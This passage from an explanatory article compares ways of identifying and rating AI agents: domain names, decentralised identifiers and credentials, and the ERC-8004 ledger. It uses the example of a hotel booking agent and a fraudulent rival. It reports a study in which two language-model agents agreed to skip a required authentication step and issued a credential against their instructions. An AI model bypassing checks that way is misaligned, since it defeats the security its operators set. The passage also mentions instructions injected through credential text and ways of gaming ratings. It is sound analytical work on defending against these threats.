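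A registrar can also suspend a domain used for fraud, which would take a seller's catalogue and Agent Card offline together. Suspension has less effect on a purchasing agent, which can send requests without a working website. Harbour would notice the suspension only if its software looked up the domain or its registration each time.

Subdomains are free, so the owner of `quickrooms.example` can create a thousand hostnames and validly register an agent at each. Harbour could count registered domains instead of hostnames, so that all thousand agents share one allowance of five rooms. But a hosting company may run agents for hundreds of unrelated businesses under its own domain, and they would have to share an allowance too. The *Agent Name Service* document acknowledges that a registration on a host's domain identifies the host but not the organisation behind the agent. Most people with a personal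 booking assistant would probably be in this position.

Even a dedicated domain doesn't prove its owner's identity. The owner of `north-gate.example` can pass every ANS check while pretending to be Northgate. According to the document, a lookalike can't inherit the real domain's history, which protects Harbour if it has dealt with Northgate before. If it hasn't, both domains are unfamiliar to it. Northgate could pay for a server certificate that also confirms its legal identity, or link its registration to an official company identifier, but ANS requires neither.

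As with WebID, a stranger who buys Northgate's lapsed domain could take over its history. The log should contain a new registration with a different key, but ordinary software updates also produce new certificates, so Harbour would need other evidence that it was still dealing with the same company.

Owning a domain is not evidence of honesty. Quickrooms could keep its domain registered for ten years and still take money for rooms it doesn't have.

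### The companies that sell the names

The industry favors domains because they already work on a huge scale. Riley notes that the domain name system handles more than 100 million queries a second. Jared Sine of GoDaddy argued that building on it would give agents an identity across the open web without recreating the closed platforms of the past. Dane Knecht of Cloudflare said doing so would address the identity and security problem "before it gets out of hand."

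Both companies sell domain names, and GoDaddy sells certificates too. Scott Courtney of GoDaddy was an author of ARD's May draft but isn't listed on version 0.91. Readers may therefore fairly ask whether the companies chose domains because domains suit agents or because they have domains to sell.

The technical argument for tying agent profiles to domain names doesn't depend on the motives of companies like GoDaddy. WebID relied on domains long before GoDaddy took an interest in agents. A company like Northgate already owns a domain and can register a thousand agents under `northgate.example` without buying another.

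The commercial interest is easier to see in the optional parts. Under the ANS design, rating services would give agents higher scores for more expensive certificates, and agents with higher scores would rank higher in search results. These certificates are evidence that a company exists, because the issuer has checked. But Quickrooms could buy one as a properly registered company, while an honest walking club that wants three rooms a year might not think it worth the money. Harbour can avoid much of this problem by using the certificate only to learn which company to bill, not to judge whether the company will pay.

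## Decentralised identifiers and signed statements by others

Harbour Travel can use a domain name to find the company behind a purchasing agent, but the information there is still Northgate's own account of itself. Two W3C standards let other parties add to that account. A decentralised identifier (DID) is a name that Northgate can create for its agent without buying a domain. A verifiable credential is a signed statement about the agent, and the signer can be an outsider. DIDs became an official standard in July 2022 (W3C, 2022), and the current version of the credentials standard followed in 2025 (Biometric Update, *Verifiable Credentials 2.0 now a W3C Standard*).

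### From a DID to a key

A DID consists of the letters `did`, the name of a method, and a string that identifies one subject. The method is a set of rules for creating such names and looking them up. If Northgate's agent had the name `did:example:7f3a9c`, Harbour's software would follow the rules of the `example` method and get a document like this:

```
{
  "id": "did:example:7f3a9c",
  "authentication": [
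    { "id": "did:example:7f3a9c#key-1",
      "type": "Multikey",
      "controller": "did:example:7f3a9c",
      "publicKeyMultibase": "z6Mk..." } ],
  "service": [
    { "id": "did:example:7f3a9c#messages",
      "type": "AgentMessaging",
      "serviceEndpoint": "https://northgate.example/api/buyer" } ]
}
```

Harbour checks the agent's signature against the public key in this document, much as in a WebID login. The main difference is where the document comes from, which *Decentralized Identifiers (DIDs) v1.1* (Sporny, Longley and colleagues, 2026) leaves to each method. Some methods use a distributed ledger, a database with identical copies on many computers, and others use an ordinary web server. The `did:key` method stores nothing, because software can generate the document from the key in the identifier.

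With a DID on a ledger, Northgate can change its keys without changing the agent's name, and a stranger can't take over the name by buying a lapsed domain. But Harbour can't tell whose identifier `7f3a9c` is. Sporny and colleagues point out that a DID by itself isn't expected to reveal whom or what it refers to, so Harbour needs somebody to tell it that this one belongs to Northgate.

### A credential for the purchasing agent

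Suppose a firm called Fairway Labs puts the purchasing agent through a series of mock bookings, and the agent passes. Fairway could issue this credential, shortened here:

```
{
  "type": ["VerifiableCredential", "BookingTestCredential"],
  "issuer": "did:example:fairway",
  "validUntil": "2027-03-01T00:00:00Z",
  "credentialSubject": {
    "id": "did:example:7f3a9c",
    "agentVersion": "2.3",
    "passed": "Group booking test" },
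  "credentialStatus": {
    "type": "BitstringStatusListEntry",
    "statusPurpose": "revocation",
    "statusListIndex": "94567",
    "statusListCredential": "https://fairway.example/status/3" },
  "proof": { "proofValue": "z5m9..." }
}
```

The `proof` is Fairway's signature on everything else. The agent keeps the credential in a digital wallet and shows it when it wants something. Xu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *AgentDID*, describe how the other side checks a credential. Harbour would go through these steps, with a check for revocation added:

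1. Harbour sends the agent a nonce, a random number for use only once.
2. The agent puts the credential and the nonce into a package and signs it with its own key.
3. Harbour looks up the agent's DID and checks this signature and the nonce. A recording of an earlier login fails here.
4. Harbour looks up Fairway's DID and checks the signature on the credential.
5. It checks that the credential is about the DID that has just signed the package, so a credential copied from another agent fails.
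6. It checks that the credential hasn't expired and that Fairway hasn't revoked it.
7. It decides whether it trusts Fairway's word on this subject.

The underlying design is still close to FOAF, because the credential is JSON-LD, and therefore RDF, and Northgate still publishes its own DID document. The difference is that Fairway's signature stays with the statement wherever the agent takes it, whereas a reader of FOAF files could tell who had made a statement only from the file it was in.

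A signed statement can still be false. W3C's *Verifiable Credentials Data Model v2.0* (2024) warns readers about this and leaves them to apply their own rules before relying on a claim. Credentials are also a poor way to pass on complaints about the holder, because the holder chooses which ones to show.

### When a language model runs the checks

*AI Agents with Decentralized Identifiers and Verifiable Credentials* (Rodriguez Garzon, Vaziry and colleagues, 2025) describes a working prototype with two security domains, comparable to two companies. Each domain had one agent that issued credentials and another that needed them. The agents' DID documents were on a test ledger run by the Province of British Columbia.

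A new agent starts with a basic credential from its company, which confirms little more than that it is an agent. It shows this to the issuing agent, which proves its own identity in return and then signs a fuller credential describing the new agent's role, abilities or permissions. When agents from the two companies connect over A2A, each presents its fuller credential and checks the other's. Harbour would then learn something about the buyer, which an ordinary A2A request doesn't guarantee.

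In this design, Northgate signs its own credential. That suits a claim that Northgate operates the agent and lets it spend up to €10,000, because Northgate has to honour that claim. But for a claim that the agent is good at booking hotels, Northgate's signature adds little to its profile, and Harbour would want a signature from Fairway.

The language models ran the whole procedure, following instructions in ordinary English. They received the messages, passed them to software tools for signing and checking, and decided what to do next. The researchers wanted the models in charge partly because a credential can contain free text, which a model can interpret without the two companies first agreeing on a format. But free text also gives a stranger another way to put instructions in front of the model, as the descriptions in Agent Cards do.

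The tests covered several OpenAI models, with 100 runs per model for issuing credentials in each company and ten for logins between companies. GPT-4.1 completed nearly all the logins and nearly all the issuing runs in one company, but few of the issuing runs in the other, even though the instructions were almost the same. Different ways of connecting the tools caused part of the gap. Models also failed to retain data they had already received, or waited indefinitely for a message that wasn't coming. In several cases a model dropped or misspelled a field in a credential while passing it along, which broke the signature.

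Most of these failures were safe, since an agent with a broken credential doesn't get in. The exception was an issuing run in which one agent failed to authenticate itself. The two agents agreed that checking in one direction was enough and issued the credential, against their instructions.

That happened once in more than 800 runs, and newer models would probably make fewer copying mistakes. But these agents were supposed to be cooperating, whereas the Quickrooms bot would have a reason to propose the same shortcut, and could propose it to a thousand hotels. Rodriguez Garzon and colleagues plan to have ordinary code pass the credentials, while the model decides when to start a conversation, what to disclose and how to interpret the claims. This should also be faster, because looking up DIDs and running the tools took less than 1% of the total time.

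### Checking the agent's present state

A credential describes an agent on the day the issuer examined it. AgentDID adds two checks at the time of the deal.

The first check is a readiness probe, in which Harbour sends the agent a small task, such as summarising a passage, looking up the date and computing a hash of the text. A correct and prompt answer shows that the agent is online, can follow instructions and can use the necessary tools. The second check compares the two agents' memories. Each agent hashes its record of the conversation so far, and if the hashes differ, one of them has lost or changed part of its record. This would catch a restarted copy of the purchasing agent that no longer remembered asking for forty rooms.

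Xu and colleagues measured their system on a test network for Ethereum, a public blockchain:

| Step | Result |
|---|---|
| Registering a DID | 15.37 seconds, and about $0.88 at average prices on the main network |
| Authentication with credentials | About 6.5 seconds |
| Readiness probe | About the same |
| Comparing conversation records | Under 1 second |
| All three checks | About 13.5 seconds |

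The total time stayed about the same whether one pair of agents or fifty pairs ran the checks at once. Most of the authentication time was spent waiting for the blockchain. A thirteen-second delay does not matter for a one-week hold on hotel rooms, but it would be a problem for an agent that makes hundreds of small purchases a minute.

The paper also includes a proof that an attacker has almost no chance of faking an agent's identity or state. The proof is weaker than it sounds for readiness, because it counts an agent as ready if it behaves correctly on the probe. The Quickrooms bot can summarise a passage and compute a hash as well as any other agent. Matching conversation records don't rule out a hijacking, since the attacker's instructions may have reached the agent through another conversation. The proof also assumes that issuers do their job correctly.

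### Who recognises the issuer

Quickrooms could set up a testing firm, create a DID for it and sign any credential it liked. The signatures would all be valid, so the only safeguard would be the last step, in which Harbour decides whether it trusts the issuer.

Rodriguez Garzon and colleagues leave open how to identify trustworthy issuers, but suggest adapting eIDAS, the EU regulation on electronic identity, which provides for official lists of trusted issuers. A W3C community draft, *Verifiable Issuers and Verifiers v0.2*, describes such lists, including a government's list for judging whether a diploma represents a proper education. Software can also ask a registry directly whether an issuer is trusted. According to the Decentralized Identity Foundation's *DIF Newsletter #64* (2026), a group working on credentials for media creators has settled on a query with four values: the party, the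 action, the resource and the authority.

Registries therefore return in a milder form. A list of issuers is much shorter than a list of agents, and Northgate can still create a thousand agents without asking whoever keeps the list. Harbour can also write its own list, which might include its bank, a hotel association and two testing firms. But an agent whose issuers are on nobody's list is hardly better off than one a registry has rejected. If most hotels copied the same list, its keeper would have much the same power as a certificate authority under ANS. Some governments also want registries of agents. Otsuka and colleagues report that guidance from Singapore's cyber security agency calls on organisations to keep a registry of trusted agents and to authenticate agents with verifiable credentials.

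AgentDID can also rely on domain names. Before an issuer signs anything about an agent's origin, it has to confirm who controls the agent, either through a trusted registry or through a DID published on a website whose owner it has verified.

Even a recognised issuer may have a conflict of interest. If operators pay for their own tests, a firm that passes nearly everyone will attract customers. Harbour could check how agents with Fairway's credential behave and drop Fairway from its list if they do badly, but it would need many bookings to judge this reliably.

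### Revoked and outdated credentials

Suppose Fairway learns that Northgate's agent had seen the test questions in advance. Fairway can't remove the credential from the agent's wallet, but it can declare the credential void. *Bitstring Status List v1.0* (Longley, Sporny and Steele, 2025) defines the W3C standard for doing this. Fairway publishes a signed list of at least 131,072 bits and gives each credential a position in it, ideally at random. The sample credential above has position 94,567. To revoke it, Fairway changes that bit from 0 to 1, and anyone who checks the current list will see the change. Revocation is permanent, but an issuer can keep a second list for suspensions, which it can lift.

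The list takes 16 kilobytes, or a few hundred bytes after compression if Fairway has revoked only a handful of credentials. It is long mainly to protect privacy. If each credential had its own status page, Fairway would see every hotel that looked up Northgate's and could work out where Northgate was shopping. When a hotel downloads the shared list, Fairway can't tell which entry it wanted. The agent can also bring a signed copy of the list so that Harbour needn't contact Fairway, although Harbour may prefer a fresher copy. Even with 131,072 positions, the list hides very little if the issuer is small, for example if Fairway has tested only three agents.

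Revocation helps only when the issuer knows that something is wrong and the verifier checks whether the statement has been revoked. AgentDID's login procedure checks the expiry date but has no step for checking revocation.

A software update is a harder case because everyone involved may believe nothing is wrong. Fairway tested version 2.3 of the purchasing agent. If Northgate moves to a different model in May, the DID, the key and the credential will all still work, and Harbour will see a pass from a test the new model never took. Xu and colleagues' sample credential records a score of 0.785 on the AgentBench benchmark and the version of the benchmark, but not which version of the agent took the test. Fairway's credential does record the agent's version, but Harbour has to trust Northgate about which version is now running.

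Otsuka and colleagues describe a stronger remedy, in which the DID document contains a hash of the model's parameters and its software version, so that changing the model invalidates the identity. Ramil and colleagues object that this hash is only a label that an issuer vouches for. An attacker who has compromised the issuer can get a swapped model approved, and nothing compares the hash with the model while it runs. Moreover, a company that rents its model from an AI developer usually can't see the parameters and so can't hash them.

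Ramil and colleagues would instead compare an agent's behaviour with its recorded pattern, a check that doesn't depend on the issuer. AgentDID has issuers look for a watermark, a hidden statistical pattern in a model's text that anyone can detect with public information. Harbour could in principle repeat that test on the day of the booking, but only for models whose makers add a watermark. More simply, Fairway could issue credentials that expire after a few weeks and retest the agent before renewing them. This limits how long a wrong credential can last but requires more tests.

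### Counting customers without tracking them

DIDs alone don't help Harbour enforce its limit of five free rooms per customer. A `did:key` name is free, and even at 88 cents per ledger entry, the eight entries needed to get forty rooms would cost about $7. Fairway's credential doesn't help either, because one owner's eight agents could all pass the test.

An issuer that limits what it signs would help. A company register could sign credentials containing the operator's company number, and Harbour could count company numbers instead of DIDs. The register would then be the central authority that Douceur's proof requires, and the count would be only as reliable as the register's checks on who may form a company.

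The designers of DIDs deliberately made it easy to have many DIDs. Sporny and colleagues want people and organisations to be able to keep different parts of their lives separate. Someone's personal assistant could use one DID with a hotel and another with a pharmacy, and the two businesses couldn't match their records by comparing DIDs. The DID documents needn't contain the person's name. Some credentials also allow selective disclosure, which lets the holder reveal one fact without the rest. In an example from the DID standard, a person reveals only their country of birth, under a DID they use with a single website.

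An agent that uses one DID everywhere loses this protection. Hotels could pool their records and reconstruct its owner's travels, and a permanent name on a public ledger makes that easier. W3C acknowledges that credentials can add to the problem because machines can easily read and match them. Xu and colleagues note that repeated checks on an agent's context and abilities could expose how it operates, but leave privacy for future work.

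Separate DIDs reduce the tracking, but they take away the agent's history. Harbour can't reward a customer for ten paid bookings if every booking comes from a new DID. And if each DID comes with a credential showing the same company number, the hotels can still match their records.

This matters little for Northgate, which can use one DID for all its hotel bookings, since a company that wants forty rooms on credit should expect to identify itself. A private traveller has a stronger case for using separate names. An issuer could check the traveller's identity and give each hotel a credential confirming only that the traveller is one real customer, but in a simple version of this scheme the issuer would know every hotel the traveller had used. Zero-knowledge proofs, which show that a statement is true without revealing the data behind it, could reduce what both the issuer and the hotel learn.

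### KYA-OS and the state of adoption

The Decentralized Identity Foundation (DIF), an industry group that promotes DIDs and credentials, is trying to turn these ideas into a common standard for agents. In March 2026 it received a framework from Vouched, a company that sells identity checks. *DIF and Vouched Advance Agentic Identity with KYA-OS* (DIF, 2026) announced the framework's new name, Know Your Agent Operating System (KYA-OS). An agent using KYA-OS has a DID, and a credential states whom it acts for and what it may do.

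The KYA-OS framework has three levels. The lowest accepts existing logins such as OpenID Connect, while full checking of DIDs and support for revocation begin at the second. A company could therefore adopt KYA-OS without using DIDs, so any future count of adopters may overstate how many use them.

There are no usage figures for KYA-OS yet. When version 1.0.0 came out, four months after the donation, Vouched reported nearly 10,000 unique visitors to the protocol's web resources, which shows interest but not use. In August DIF was still discussing whether to list projects that build on KYA-OS.

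*Mapping the Agentic AI Protocol Stack* (Edwards, 2026), a DIF guest post from 1 December, compares downloads and programming activity across the competing protocols in mid-November. Companies have largely settled on A2A for communication between agents and MCP for access to tools, but agent identity has many competing designs and no clear winner. The most downloaded identity project in the comparison, Cloudflare's Web Bot Auth, uses neither DIDs nor credentials. This is notable because Edwards runs two companies in this field, including one whose ledger KYA-OS can use. Web Bot Auth lets a website check which agent is making a request, but it doesn't cover whom the agent is acting for or what that party has authorised.

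## ERC-8004, an open ledger where agents register themselves

ERC-8004 stores agents' references on a public ledger, where the agents can't remove them. An agent with verifiable credentials, by contrast, can show strangers its good references and withhold the bad ones. *ERC-8004* (De Rossi, Crapis and Ellis, 2025) proposed the system in August 2025 as a standard for the Ethereum blockchain. Anyone can register an agent without review. The system went live on Ethereum on 29 January 2026 and on two other blockchains, BNB Smart Chain and Base, a few days later. Because every entry is public, researchers have measured what people do when anyone can register.

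### One agent, from registration to validation

Suppose Harbour Travel wants buyers to find its booking agent. It writes a registration file and publishes it on its website:

```
{
  "name": "Harbour booking agent",
  "description": "Quotes, holds and books hotel rooms for groups.",
  "image": "https://harbour.example/agent.png",
  "services": [
    { "name": "A2A",
      "endpoint": "https://harbour.example/.well-known/agent-card.json" }
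  ],
  "registrations": [
    { "agentId": 51200, "agentRegistry": "eip155:8453:0x8004..." }
  ],
  "supportedTrust": ["reputation"]
}
```

The real file also needs a `type` field that identifies the format. The `services` list leads to Harbour's Agent Card, so the file can stay short. The agent then goes through these steps:

1. Harbour sends the file's URI to the Identity Registry and pays a transaction fee. The registry is a smart contract, a program on the blockchain that anyone can run by sending it a transaction. It creates a token with the next free number, 51200, and records the URI and the owner's address. Harbour adds the number to its file.
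2. Northgate's purchasing agent finds the entry, reads the file, follows the link to the Agent Card and books forty rooms.
3. After the stay, Northgate sends a rating to the Reputation Registry. It gives the agent's number, a value such as 95, and up to two tags, such as "booking". It can add a link to a longer review with proof of payment, plus a hash that would reveal later changes to the review.
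4. Harbour can attach a reply. Northgate can revoke the rating, which marks it as withdrawn but doesn't delete it.
5. Harbour asks for a check of its work by sending the Validation Registry a validator's address and a link to the evidence. The validator answers with a score from 0 to 100.

A validator might rerun the task after putting down a deposit that it loses if it reports falsely. It might instead check a cryptographic proof that a particular model produced the output, or a processor's attestation of which program it ran. None of these checks would show that forty guests got beds, so Harbour would need what Ethereum's specification calls a trusted judge, perhaps a hotel association that telephones the guests.

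The fifth step isn't yet possible with the official contracts on the main networks. In April, Quicknode's *Contract addresses + ABIs* (2026) listed the Validation Registry only on test networks. In September, Singh's *What is ERC-8004?* (2026) reported that the registry's developers had pulled it back for rework. A stranger can therefore judge an agent only by its description and ratings.

In an earlier revision, ratings ran from 0 to 100 and a client needed the agent's signed permission to give one. The live contract has neither rule, and anyone can rate an agent except its owner and the operators the owner has authorised. Harbour can no longer block an unhappy customer's rating by withholding permission, but a competitor that never booked a room can now rate it.

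### What it shares with FOAF

Harbour's registration file is much like a FOAF profile. Harbour writes it, publishes it at a URI and can put anything in it. According to Ethereum's security notes, the design can tie a file to a registered agent but can't guarantee that the advertised abilities are "functional and non-malicious". The tie gives some protection against theft, because if Quickrooms registers an entry that points to Harbour's file, a buyer can see that the file lists Harbour's registration number, not Quickrooms's.

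FOAF had no common list, so crawlers missed any profile that nobody had linked to. Every ERC-8004 agent on a given blockchain gets its number from the same contract, and a crawler can read the entries in order. No single company runs the ledger, so none can refuse Harbour an entry or delete it later. But a commenter in the forum thread *ERC-8004* objected that requiring everyone to use the same contract would force agents into one method of finding and identifying each other, whereas A2A allows several registries.

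The ledger's history is permanent, but Harbour can edit or delete a description stored on its own website. It could make the description permanent by writing the whole text into the ledger, as the owners of 81% of the agents on BNB Smart Chain have done.

A registration can also be sold, because its token is the same type as the NFTs that people trade as collectibles. Singh warns that an agent's ratings transfer with the registration. Quickrooms could buy an honest hotel agent's entry and change the URI, much as a stranger can buy a lapsed domain. The ledger would record the sale, so a careful customer would check when the current owner took over.

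### How many agents are behind the registrations

Xiong, Li and colleagues (2026) made the most thorough count in *Can Trustless Agents Be Trusted?*. They collected every registration and rating on three blockchains up to 13 May 2026, then tried to fetch the description files.

| | Ethereum | BNB Smart Chain | Base |
|---|---|---|---|
| Registered agents | 32,343 | 90,145 | 50,985 |
| No address for a description | 53% | 9% | 37% |
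| Valid description that lists a service | 3% | 4% | 15% |
| Agents owned by the top 1% of wallets | 58.5% | 12.1% | 54.9% |
| Ratings | 3,058 | 29,444 | 122,798 |

So a stranger can't learn how to use an agent from most of the 173,473 entries. The paper's abstract describes the few entries in the third row as having a "live" service, but the researchers checked only that the file listed a service.

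The earliest entries were even emptier. Liu (2026), in *A dataset of early blockchain-registered AI agents on Ethereum*, examined the first 10,000 agents, all registered within eight hours. About ten weeks later, 2,144 of them listed an address for a description file, and Liu's software could read 72 of those files.

There is less evidence on how many services respond. ASPERN, a company that sells data about the agent economy, reported in October 2026 that 683 of the 2,579 hosts it had probed responded, or about a quarter. A response shows only that a server is running, not that it can perform a task such as booking a room. By then ASPERN had counted 941,317 registrations, 22% of them with a readable description. These are a vendor's headline figures, so they deserve less weight than the May crawl.

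The totals from different sources don't form a reliable trend. *The Web4 Agent Economy* (Jin, Wu and colleagues, 2026) reports 386,665 agents on 26 blockchains, based on data from a public registry interface on 3 August. Its figure for Base is 40,591, about ten thousand fewer than Xiong and colleagues found in May. The ledger keeps old entries, so the two sources probably counted differently. Jin and colleagues also found that agents are registered and rated largely on different blockchains. BNB Smart Chain had 62% of the agents and 2% of the ratings, while Base had 10% of the agents and 79% of the ratings.

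Wallet ownership doesn't reliably show how many operators are behind the agents. Liu traced the first 10,000 agents to 394 wallets, which suggests that a few operators registered them in bulk. But some platforms register agents for their customers. On Base, an account associated with the platform Nookplot received 6,975 entries and passed on 6,909 of them to different addresses. Evenly spread ownership doesn't prove that there are many operators either. The top 1% of wallets on BNB Smart Chain own only 12.1% of the agents, yet 85.2% of the agents there with usable descriptions take them from just two templates. One party can spread its entries over thousands of wallets, so Harbour couldn't use wallets to count customers.

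### Who writes the ratings

In *Does ERC-8004 Form an Agent-to-Agent Trust Network?*, OB-David studied about 34,000 agents on Ethereum up to 9 June 2026 and found that about 95% had never received a rating. A reader replied that agents may do much of their business off the ledger, so having no ratings doesn't prove that an agent is inactive.

Xiong and colleagues tested whether the existing reviewers were independent. A new wallet needs money for its first transaction fee, so they traced who had sent that money to each reviewer's wallet and grouped wallets whose money led back to the same source.

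| | Ethereum | BNB Smart Chain | Base |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reviewers linked to others | 73.5% | 59.2% | 90.6% |
| Ratings from linked reviewers | 41.4% | 96.3% | 92.6% |
| Rated agents with no ratings left without them | 15.8% | 77.9% | 86.8% |

A shared source of money is evidence of common control, but not proof. The method can wrongly link unrelated customers whose first money came from the same exchange, and it can miss a careful attacker who funds each wallet separately. Where an agent also had other ratings, the linked ones typically raised its average by 11 points on Ethereum but lowered it by 9 on BNB Smart Chain, so some of these reviewers may be automated testing services.

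Other behaviour is harder to explain innocently. On Base, one operator funded 80 wallets through a single contract. Each wallet gave ten agents a score of 100, and 79 of the wallets never sent another transaction.

Hardly any ratings come with evidence that the reviewer had used the agent. On each of the three blockchains, at least 98.7% of ratings had neither proof of payment nor a link to a task. Submitting a rating cost a median of 5.5 cents on Ethereum and about a quarter of a cent on Base.

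It takes very few ratings to change an agent's score, because the contract's summary is a plain average. If an agent has *n* ratings with an average of *m*, an attacker can move the average to any target *t* with a single rating of

> *x* = (*n* + 1)*t* − *nm*

The most-rated agent had 1,552 ratings with an average of 99.9. One rating of about −155,000 would bring that average down to zero, and the contract would accept it because it allows values as large as 10³⁸, positive or negative. Software that caps values at 100 prevents this. Even with that cap, the median agent needs only one more rating of 100 to reach an average of 90.

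Even without an attack, the averages don't mean much, because the same field holds scores out of 5, scores out of 100 and revenue in dollars. Reviewers have used the tag "review" for both kinds of score. Xiong and colleagues compared 159 agents with ratings on both BNB Smart Chain and Base, and found almost no relation between an agent's two scores (a correlation of 0.05). The scores should have been more alike if they mostly measured how good an agent was.

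### Counting only reviewers one already trusts

ERC-8004 acknowledges in its security notes that Sybil attacks can inflate the reputation of fake agents, so it lets each reader decide whose ratings count. The live contract won't calculate an average until the reader supplies a list of reviewers. If Northgate lists three companies it has dealt with for years, ratings from a million fake wallets can't affect the average.

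This protects an established buyer well, but it usually leaves the buyer with no ratings to read. By May, the 618 reviewers on Ethereum had rated an average of 2.5 agents each. If Northgate trusted ten typical reviewers, their ratings would cover at most about 25 of the 32,343 agents and probably wouldn't include the hotel agent it was considering.

A newcomer that trusts nobody has no list to supply. It could get every address that has rated Harbour from the contract and supply them all, but that would filter out nobody. It could also rely on a service such as Helixa, which ignores the contract's average and calculates its own score for agents on Base. It would then have to trust Helixa, which could become as powerful as a dominant search index if most buyers relied on it.

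Singh recommends another filter, counting only ratings that include proof of payment. A newcomer can apply it without knowing any of the reviewers, but it too leaves very few ratings. On Base, 669 of the 122,798 ratings included a payment reference from x402, a protocol that agents use to pay for services. For all but one of these, the money went to the same marketplace's escrow account, so a buyer using this filter would see almost no ratings from anyone but that marketplace's customers.

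A genuine payment also doesn't prove that the customer is independent. Quickrooms could pay itself from a second wallet and leave a rating of 100. The ban on rating one's own agent wouldn't stop this, because the contract identifies owners only by address. Two dishonest sellers could also make small purchases from each other and give each other high ratings.

A list of trusted reviewers can still let bought ratings through. If Quickrooms pays a company on Northgate's list for a good review, the review will pass the filter and look like the company's honest ones. Northgate could drop the company from its list after a bad experience, but Northgate would already have paid for the rooms.

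Xiong and colleagues propose limiting the combined influence of wallets funded from the same source. That would have restrained the operator with the 80 wallets, but not one who funded each wallet from a different source. They also suggest that reviewers put down a deposit, which they would lose if someone successfully disputed their rating. This would make fake reviews more expensive, but somebody would have to decide whether a guest's complaint about a hotel was false.

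*AgentValve* (2026) instead limits trust through links between agents, much as Advogato did. This reduces the damage when an honest agent trusts Quickrooms by mistake, but is less useful to a newcomer with no links.
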